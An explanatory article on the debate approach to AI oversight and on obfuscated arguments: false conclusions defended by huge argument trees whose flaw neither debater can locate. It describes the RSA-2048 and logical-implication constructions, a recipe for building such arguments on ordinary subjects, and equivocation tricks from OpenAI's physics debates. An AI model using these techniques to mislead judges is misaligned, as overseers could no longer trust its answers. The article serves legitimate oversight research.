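# Obfuscated arguments: false conclusions defended by flaws that neither the opponent nor the judge can find

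## How is a debate meant to let a weak judge reach the truth?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the debater the judge prefers. The researchers who proposed the method expected true answers to win, because the debater defending the true answer can point out the mistake in the opposing argument. Obfuscated arguments are a major obstacle to this method. They are large arguments for false conclusions, and neither debater can find the mistake in them with reasonable effort.

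### Judging what one could not have produced

AI developers train their systems partly by rewarding good answers, which requires telling good answers from bad ones. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do this. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, guessed that human mathematicians would need years to reconstruct its ideas.

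Most work has no such checker. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI carrying out a social science research project. The AI might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and build its paper on the most surprising one. Choosing a result this way often produces flukes, and an expert who read only the finished paper could easily miss that the AI had done it.

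Rewarding answers for how good they look does not help a weak judge reach the truth. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to paying a physicist according to how good the answers seem to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. They also mention an AI in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip the human evaluator watched.

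Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered what a person can still do as tasks get harder. Someone who can do a task can demonstrate it for a machine to copy. Someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still say which of two attempts looks better. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point it out, but its criticism may be wrong for equally subtle reasons, so the first AI needs a chance to reply, then the second does too, and the repeated replies become a debate.

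### The game

Both AIs see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The judge may be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. One side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters are normally copies of the same model, which keeps them equal in strength. Over many debates, training reinforces whatever wins. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge most of the time. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

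Each AI chooses which answer to defend, so both may give the same one. The hope is that after enough training, both will try to give the true answer. When they disagree, "the honest debater" means the one defending the correct answer, and "the dishonest debater" means the one defending an incorrect answer.

In the paper's example, a person asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute has now narrowed from the best destination to how long a passport takes, which the judge can check. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

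The debate leaves out many things that bear on the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. Alice also loses if she changes her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer. This rule keeps the debate on a single line of argument, though it would be odd in a conversation between people, who ought to learn from each other as they talk.

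*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to real use. One AI submits a large software change and another attacks it. The attacker claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces through the function step by step. The attacker disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number without having to understand the code.

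### One path down the tree

An answer of this kind rests on an argument tree. The claim is at the top, the subclaims that support it are below, and each of those has subclaims of its own, down to the leaves, which are statements simple enough for the judge to decide. A recursive debate follows only one path down the tree. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach a leaf. The judge's ruling on that leaf settles the whole debate.

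Suppose every claim has 10 subclaims and the tree has 5 levels below the top. The tree then has 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 leaves, and the judge sees one of them. Adding a level would make the full argument ten times larger but add only one round to the debate. In general, a tree with *q* subclaims per claim and *d* levels has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, while a path from the top to a leaf has only *d* steps.

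Checking one leaf in 100,000 can be enough for the judge because Bob chooses the path to it, and he wants to win. If the leaf were drawn at random and only one were false, the judge would see the false one about once in 100,000 debates. But if Alice's claim is false and would follow from her ten subclaims, at least one of the ten is false, and Bob picks that one, provided he can tell which it is. If he can do the same at each level, after five choices he reaches a false leaf, which the judge can recognise as false. If Alice's claim is true and she has broken it down correctly, every leaf is true, so Bob cannot lead the judge to a false one.

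Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation on the podcast AXRP. When the judge watches one debater search the other's tree for a flaw and end at a sound leaf, the judge learns something about the whole tree. This only works if the searcher is playing well, she said, so the judge can learn little from a single transcript between untrained debaters. She also pointed out that some knowledge is hard to lay out as a tree. An AI may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the examples in its training data, and it is unclear how a judge could check that without going through the data.

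Theorists of debate ask for two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim loses to an honest opponent, however cleverly they argue. Either is easy to get alone, since a judge could reject every claim for perfect soundness or accept every claim for perfect completeness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states both guarantees as probabilities. When the honest side plays as prescribed, the judge must accept a true claim with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, and a false claim with probability at most *s*, which is below one half. The gap between *c* and *s* can be modest, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

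### The bet that lying is harder

Whether debate has these properties with human judges depends on the 2018 proposal's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar needs every part of a false argument to survive inspection, while a critic needs to find only one part that doesn't. Each new lie told to protect an old one must also fit the known facts. If the claim is right, an AI trained to win will do best by being honest, and debate will move judges more towards true conclusions than false ones, an expectation called truth's advantage. If it is wrong, the same training will produce AIs that are skilled at deceiving judges.

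Some informal evidence came from a game that OpenAI staff played with photographs. Two players can see a picture of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice says it is a cat, Bob has to say it is a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green, and Bob has to invent another explanation. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the honest player tended to win, even though staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

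Irving and colleagues also measured the effect of debate in an experiment with no people and no language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one digit. When the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the judge might accept, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%. The result is encouraging, but the setting favors the honest debater, because a revealed pixel cannot be false and six pixels are too few for a long chain of reasoning in which a mistake could go unnoticed.

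"AI Safety via Debate" treats whether debate favors the truth as an empirical question and raises concerns about the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. It also describes a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and the judge understands almost nothing of either statement. The debaters must then continue until they disagree about an inference so small that the judge can check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. It is hard to know without experiments whether people are any good at this.

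### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues studied debate under ideal conditions by replacing the human judge with a simple computer program and asking which problems a debate could then settle. They answered using complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems. Complexity theorists usually consider a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube.

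P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though the proof may take far longer to find, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, such as working out who wins a board game under perfect play, as long as the rules limit the length of a game. The number of possible games is enormous, but the computer can check them one at a time and reuse the same memory.

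These classes correspond to how much the judge gets to hear. A judge who hears nothing has to solve the problem alone, which gives P. A judge who hears one statement from one AI can check a proof, which gives NP. If Bob may reply, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that stands up to every possible reply. Further rounds add further layers, and the judge's program *H* ends up evaluating a formula of this shape for the question *q*:

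∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …)

The formula is true if Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE. So every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both sides play as well as possible.

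Debate with a fixed number of rounds has an advantage over a judge working alone only if NP is larger than P. Nobody had proved that NP is larger by late November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Counting primes illustrates the result. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count, and says there are 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The parts must add up to 7, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits that into 2 from 9 to 12 and 1 from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 9 to 12. She says there is one prime in 9 and 10 and another in 11 and 12. Bob picks 9 and 10, and Alice has to name the prime, so she names 9. The judge divides 9 by 3 and finds that it is not prime. Four halvings are enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred are enough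 for 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. In both cases, the judge only has to check some additions and test one number.

An older theorem lets a judge verify any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted AI. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that debate needs two because this theorem holds only for problems with an exact mathematical definition. A person can answer questions, but human judgement has no code to inspect. Theorists therefore represent it by a human-judgement oracle, which answers one question in a single step. The single-AI theorem fails when a problem involves such an oracle, but competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again.

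A judge can decide a debate after reading very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if debate can settle a problem efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the question's length adds only a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading.

These PSPACE results assume a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. The second assumption matters more than the prime example suggests. Before Bob can say which of Alice's two numbers is wrong, he has to know the true count in at least one half. This is easy for numbers up to 16. For numbers up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps. With *n* = 200, Bob would need about 2<sup>100</sup> steps, far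 more than any existing computer can run in a reasonable time. Real debaters are AI systems with limited time and hardware. With those limits, Bob may be quite sure that Alice's conclusion is false and still not know which of her ten subclaims to attack.

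## How can an argument hide a flaw that nobody can find?

A teacher who knows that the answer to a long calculation is 412 can mark 437 wrong without reading the working. She can find the mistake if the working fills half a page, but knowing the right answer hardly helps her find it in thousands of pages. Similarly, Bob may know that the conclusion of a large argument tree is false but be unable to find the flaw.

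In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described how a dishonest debater can exploit this. An obfuscated argument, as they define it, meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search would probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

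They add that an honest debater must have no way to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the debater's argument if it had one.

Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, yet the judge doesn't learn this from the debate. The failure would be unremarkable if neither debater knew, since a debate cannot draw out knowledge that neither side has. The number of flaws matters because a critic can find common flaws by checking steps at random. Thirty random checks will find a wrong step about 96% of the time if one step in ten is wrong, but only about 3% of the time if one step in 1,024 is wrong.

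Alice built the argument, but she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She thinks each step is probably true, for the same reasons Bob does, and can sincerely say so if the judge asks about one. Because she doesn't know which statement is false, she doesn't steer the conversation away from it, and even skilful questions can't get her to reveal where it is.

In its description of the problem, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing". Under the older debate rules, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opposing argument loses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for the dishonest side to force a draw.

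An argument can hide a flaw in this way only if its structure differs from that of the debaters' own reasons for rejecting its conclusion. An AI may have learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly, but Alice can divide the question into subquestions that those concepts don't help answer.

### A number with no factors

The standard example comes from arithmetic. A composite number is one that can be written as a product of two smaller whole numbers, its factors. The obvious way to prove that a number is composite is to name a factor, but some tests prove that a factor exists without finding one.

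One such test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If an odd number *n* is prime, then dividing 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 91, the test needs the remainder when 2<sup>90</sup> is divided by 91. Dividing 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 by 91 leaves 1, because 45 × 91 = 4,095. So 2<sup>84</sup>, which equals (2<sup>12</sup>)<sup>7</sup>, also leaves 1. Multiplying by the remaining 2<sup>6</sup> shows that 2<sup>90</sup> leaves 64. A prime would have left 1, so the calculation proves that 91 is composite without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. Fermat's test misses some composite numbers. An improved version, the Miller-Rabin test, is very reliable after a few repetitions, and a computer can run it in a moment on a number with hundreds of digits.

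Finding the factors is far harder. Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it on ordinary computers, and RSA encryption depends on factoring being difficult. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit (2,048-bit) composite number from a public factoring challenge.

Suppose Alice must defend the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, she divides the range of possible factors into *q* intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows from the Miller-Rabin test that at least one of her claims is false. He picks an interval, she divides it into *q* smaller ones, and they repeat this until the interval contains a single number. The judge then divides RSA-2048 by that number.

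Suppose *q* is 2 and the debaters look only at numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. This range is enough because the smaller of two factors is never above the square root. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of Alice's two intervals is bad at the start. The square root has 309 digits, so reaching a single number takes about 1,024 halvings. If Bob picks the wrong half even once, everything Alice claims from then on is true. The judge does the final division, finds a remainder and rules for Alice. If Bob guesses every time, his chance of ending at the factor is below 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>.

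Bob cannot do much better than guess which half is bad unless he can factor the number. If he had a quick and reliable way to tell, he could use it 1,024 times to find the factor. Alice is in the same position, but she can produce each pair of claims immediately without knowing the factors. Barnes and Christiano have her choose the dividing point so that both debaters think a factor is about equally likely on either side, which stops Bob from benefiting from a rough knowledge of where factors tend to lie.

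Barnes and Christiano offer this only as a simplified illustration and don't expect it to defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that checking a proof that the primality test works is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody has found a mistake in his proof, that is good evidence that it has none, whereas the failure to find a factor is no evidence that RSA-2048 is prime.

### Is factoring still out of reach?

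The example works only if neither debater can factor a number of this size, and in 2026 AI made it possible to factor larger numbers than before. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. According to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), this was the largest RSA challenge number yet factored, and factoring it took the equivalent of about 30 years on one graphics processor. The site estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> times as much work by the same method, or roughly a trillion processor-years. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper attacks on older 1,024-bit keys, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

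False rumours then spread that AI had broken RSA altogether, and Martin (2026) corrected them on 1 December in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A day later, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the agency's list of suspect algorithms that the problem was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which rest on different mathematics from RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already left those curves out. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems.

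RSA-2048 remains unfactored as far as anyone outside these companies and the government can tell, so the example still works. It could fail one day, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Alice would then need another problem where it is easy to know that something exists but hard to find it.

### One false leaf in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that does not depend on factoring. Alice can use it to defend any false claim, as long as she has a supply of statements that neither debater can settle.

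Alice is defending a false claim, *F*. She picks a statement *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely, for example that the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π is even. She then claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* ("if *A*, then *F*"). In logic, *A* ⇒ *F* is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. If both of Alice's claims were true, *F* would be true, so one of them must be false. If the digit is even, *A* ⇒ *F* is false. If the digit is odd, *A* is false. Bob would have to know whether the digit is even to say which claim to attack.

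Alice then splits each claim again. To defend *A*, she picks another statement *B* that is 50% likely and claims *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, she picks a statement *C* and does the same. This gives four leaves:

| Case | *B* ⇒ *A* | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* true, *C* true | true | true | false | true |
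| *A* true, *C* false | true | true | true | false |
| *A* false, *B* true | false | true | true | true |
| *A* false, *B* false | true | false | true | true |

If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each case has a probability of 1/4. Every case has exactly one false leaf, in a different column each time, so each leaf has a 1/4 chance of being false.

The pattern continues to any depth. Any claim *P* can be split into *Q* ⇒ *P* and (*Q* ⇒ *P*) ⇒ *P*. If *P* is true, both parts are true, because an if-then statement with a true right side is always true. If *P* is false, exactly one part is false, the first if *Q* is true and the second if *Q* is false. Each round of splitting doubles the number of leaves, and if the original claim is false, exactly one leaf is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. After twenty there are more than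 a million.

This takes Alice very little work. The debate follows one path through the tree, so she writes two statements per round, or twenty in total for a tree with 1,024 leaves.

Bob's beliefs about the leaves are also hard to use. He thinks each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true, but he is certain that at least one is false. These beliefs are consistent because the leaves depend on one another. If each leaf independently had the same small chance of being false, all 1,024 would be true about 37% of the time, but here they never are. The debate, however, ends at a single leaf, which Alice says is true and Bob says is very probably true. Even a judge who could settle that leaf perfectly would side with Alice 1,023 times out of 1,024.

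### A recipe for ordinary subjects

A judge would be suspicious if Alice tried to prove a historical claim from the digits of π. For ordinary subjects she needs subclaims that seem relevant, and Barnes and Christiano give a general method for finding them. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend, true or not. She looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support her answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, then repeats the procedure.

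Suppose Alice has to argue that an old letter is genuine. She and her opponent have both studied thousands of letters and can tell that this one is a forgery, though neither could fully explain how they know. The letter mentions a spring fair in Lyon, so Alice claims that its supposed author was in Lyon that March. He probably would have been if the letter were genuine, but since it is a forgery, he may or may not have been there, and we can't tell from the surviving records. She adds that if he was in Lyon, the letter must be his, because few people elsewhere knew about the fair.

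Bob knows that these two claims cannot both be true. Either the man was not in Lyon, or the inference from his presence there to the letter is wrong. Whichever claim Bob attacks, Alice divides it again. To show that the man was in Lyon, she might cite a toll record with his surname and argue that it refers to him rather than his cousin. Bob can't tell which of them the record refers to, just as he couldn't tell whether the man was in Lyon.

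The odds need to be close to even because Bob will attack whichever part looks weaker. If the claim about Lyon were 90% likely to be false, he would attack it and usually be right. If it were 10% likely to be false, he would attack the inference, which would be wrong 90% of the time. At 50%, neither choice gives him an advantage. With *q* subclaims and one flaw among them, Alice does best when each has a 1 in *q* chance of containing it.

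Repetition helps Alice because Bob is likely to attack a true subclaim eventually. From then on, she has the easier job of defending the truth, and the false subclaims he passed over remain unchallenged. Barnes and Christiano note that a debater who is allowed to assume many substantial and relevant falsehoods can easily defend one more.

The logical construction is a purer form of the same method. *B* ⇒ *P* is always true if *P* is true, and true exactly half the time if *P* is false. If the judge accepts *B* ⇒ *P*, Alice needs only *B* to prove *P*.

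### Bluffs, ambiguity and planted flaws

Unlike a bluff, an obfuscated argument can usually survive a challenge, though the two are easy to confuse. Alice was bluffing when she claimed that there were 7 primes up to 16, and she lost because Bob could count them. With an obfuscated argument, she can invite him to challenge any step he likes, because the step he picks will almost certainly hold up.

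Ambiguity is a separate trick, in which a dishonest debater makes a vague statement early on and later claims whichever meaning is convenient. Barnes and Christiano had found a remedy in cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of which branch of the argument the debate has followed, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit that branch. A dishonest debater must then settle every detail in advance or risk being contradicted by the copy.

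The designers of this rule expected that once a liar had settled every detail, the honest debater could concentrate on the flaw. But an obfuscated argument can have every detail settled from the start. Bob still doesn't know where to look for the flaw, even though the steps have definite meanings and Alice's copies all give the same answers.

A liar may also know where the flaw is because she put it there. If Alice had made a large composite number by multiplying two secret primes, she would know which interval contained a factor, and Bob would have no quick way to work it out. Her argument would look no different to Bob or the judge. But because Alice would know where the flaw was, a better way of getting AIs to reveal what they know could expose it. With RSA-2048, Alice doesn't know the factors either, so the judge would learn only that her conclusion is false, even if she confessed fully.

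Irving and others warned that good play in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. Years later, while running debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano observed that people arguing in ordinary language can often create this problem deliberately.

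## What happened when people debated physics problems under these rules?

Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI ran these debates in 2019 and 2020, with people playing the AIs. Two people who knew physics debated a physics problem, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and a judge who knew little physics picked the winner. Barnes and colleagues hoped that rules that helped judges get the truth from human experts would also work on AIs that know more than their judges. If the rules failed with people, they would probably fail with AIs too.

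The work was more like testing a prototype than running a controlled experiment. The team ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, changed the rules and tried again. On AXRP, Barnes said "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it.

### Icebergs in the bath

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. The team wanted questions that the debaters could answer confidently but attentive judges often got wrong. A question about a slinky, a loose coiled spring, was a problem because videos showed what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why.

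One favourite problem, which neorich posted to a physics forum in *Icebergs in Baths*, involves three icebergs floating in baths full to the brim. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water and one a railway spike. The reader has to say what happens to each water level when the ice melts. The level stays the same in the first two baths, because a floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water and the melted ice fills exactly that space. It falls in the third, because the spike sinks and then displaces only its own volume of water.

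The air bubble puzzled neorich, whose mistake was reasonable enough for a dishonest debater to exploit. Air has weight, so neorich expected the bubble to press the iceberg slightly deeper and the water level to fall when the air escaped. Other forum members replied that this would be true only of compressed air. A bubble at ordinary pressure makes no more difference than a hollow of the same size in the top of the ice.

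The judges also caused problems. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rushed through the task in 2019, and later recruits from a service called Positly were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano therefore required judges to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept out people who might have solved the debate problem unaided. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders who were good at "argumentation and deception" to try to beat the team's trained honest debaters. It offered new honest debaters $30 an hour. Judges had five minutes to decide the final round.

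In 2019, debates stayed unreliable even when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The write-ups contain neither the number of debates nor the judges' accuracy, so an outsider cannot tell how close the team came to this target.

### How liars won, and how the rules changed

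In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which questions were still open, and the dishonest debater could keep the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

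The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters write two to four short claims supporting their answers and object to the other side's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, which should be about something narrow, so a liar gains little by changing the subject.

Debating in rounds also let Alice mislead the judge with claims that were each true but together suggested something false. Bob had to pick one claim to attack, and the attack would fail because the claim was true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had claimed in that round. Bob could then choose that question and explain why Alice's claims didn't support her answer. The researchers also had judges compare two answers instead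 of deciding whether a statement was true, because some statements, such as "the King of France is bald", are not clearly true or false.

A liar could also keep a debate from ending. If the rules pick at random who chooses the next topic, Alice can return to the same question every time she is picked, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. The solution was to make debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next topic, and to end the debate when neither is willing to do so. Suppose a debater gains ten points for winning and loses one for each choice. If Bob needs four choices to reach Alice's mistake, he still gains six points overall. If Alice attacks an honest argument, she keeps losing points and never finds a mistake that would win them back.

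The debates also needed a rule for scoring probabilities. Suppose a statement is 98% likely to be true. Bob says 98%, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, Alice wins 98 times out of 100 by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano switched to a proper scoring rule, under which debaters maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. With a logarithmic score, Alice gains about 0.02 points over Bob in each of the 98 cases where the statement is true but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so she finishes almost 9 points behind.

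The last change dealt with claims that depend on each other. Bob may know that Alice's claims *A* and *B* cannot both be true but not know which is false. If he gives each a probability of 50%, his answers don't show this conflict, since two independent claims at 50% would both be true a quarter of the time. Under the new rule, he judges each claim assuming that Alice's earlier ones are correct, so he can give *A* 50% and *B* 0%.

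### Questioning a saved copy

Liars also switched between meanings of the same term. On the iceberg question, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the bath overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, whose total displacement doesn't change, or the ice alone, which displaces more once the air has gone. The debater meant the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent attacked the step from there to the overflow. This switch is hard to explain within 250 characters to someone who doesn't know physics.

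The remedy for ambiguous terms was cross-examination. For example, Bob can ask a saved copy of his opponent whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy cannot tell which meaning will help its argument later.

- If it answers "only the ice", Bob attacks the step to the overflow, because the bath overflows only if the total displacement rises.
- If it answers "ice and air", Bob attacks the claim that this whole object sinks lower, because the air escapes.
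- If different copies give different answers, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge spends no time on it until Bob quotes an answer. A debater who refuses to answer should find it hard to use the disputed phrase later, because Bob can quote the refusal.

The team couldn't save copies of human debaters, so it used substitutes. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could replay the debate from the point where the disputed term first appeared. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered in the debater's place. The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but worried about its effects on training. Alice would do best if her copies agreed with each other but were unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected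 that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would stick to.

Barnes and colleagues reported a proof that, in theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle, from the class of problems called PSPACE to the class called NEXP. A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, meaning the number of steps can roughly double with each symbol added to the question. Such a proof may be far too long for anyone to read.

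To see why copies help, suppose Alice misstates the result of a computation that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and fills an enormous memory. She describes the contents of the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. If her descriptions were complete, Bob could work out which half contained an error, attack it, and repeat until a single step was left. But a complete description is too long for the judge, so Alice gives a vague one that fits many possible contents and interprets it differently depending on which half Bob attacks.

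With cross-examination, Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice for one bit of the memory at one moment, such as bit 5,000 after a million steps. The copy doesn't know which half he is attacking. If Alice's copies answer consistently, their answers define a complete record of the computation, even though nobody writes it out. Bob can predict the answers because he is a copy of the same model. He uses the record to narrow the dispute to one wrong step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the answers are inconsistent, he asks for the same bit several times and shows the judge the conflict.

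This result, like the one for PSPACE, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob has to find the error in an exponentially long record. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with real debaters, a judge can trust essentially only what the debaters have the computing power to verify.

### The trick that survived

The team ran into the remaining problem in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes argued both sides. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, under which a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, if its height doesn't change and it loses no energy. The principle seemed to imply higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly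 sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and sided with it. The team didn't want to rely on that, because a judge who doesn't understand the subject cannot weigh two large arguments against each other.

Barnes and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen in a counting problem. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for a long range of numbers, but within that range they can count exactly only in very short intervals and must estimate the count for longer ones. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She splits the range in half and adds about 4 to her estimate for each half, then splits the excess again in the next round. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 intervals with only about 8 errors among them. Bob chooses blindly, so he ends at an interval with an error less than 1% of the time. By the time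 the intervals are short enough for him to count exactly, Alice's claim about the one he has reached is probably correct.

The new rules make debaters reveal or commit to what they know, but an obfuscated argument depends on something neither debater knows. Penalizing debaters for choosing the topic helps an honest debater who can find the mistake. Bob can't find it, so he takes a penalty for every guess and usually gains nothing, though the rule was meant to penalize liars. Scoring rules don't help either, because Alice can sincerely assign a leaf claim the same 99.9% probability as Bob does.

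Conditioning looks more promising because it lets Bob express what he does know. In the forged letter example, he could give a 50% probability that the supposed author was in Lyon, and a probability near zero that the letter is genuine if the author was there. But Bob then has to argue the second point as though the author had been in Lyon, which may be false. Each further round can add another false assumption in Alice's favour.

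### The published trees

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for wrong answers to three of the physics questions: the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers beneath a node are supposed to imply its dishonest answer. In one tree, "yes" answers to two subquestions are meant to show that "It speeds up" is correct. The problem resembles a puzzle about a ball whose string winds around a pole. The physicist Chad Orzel explains that each trip around the pole takes less time, so the ball appears to speed up, but its speed along its path doesn't change.

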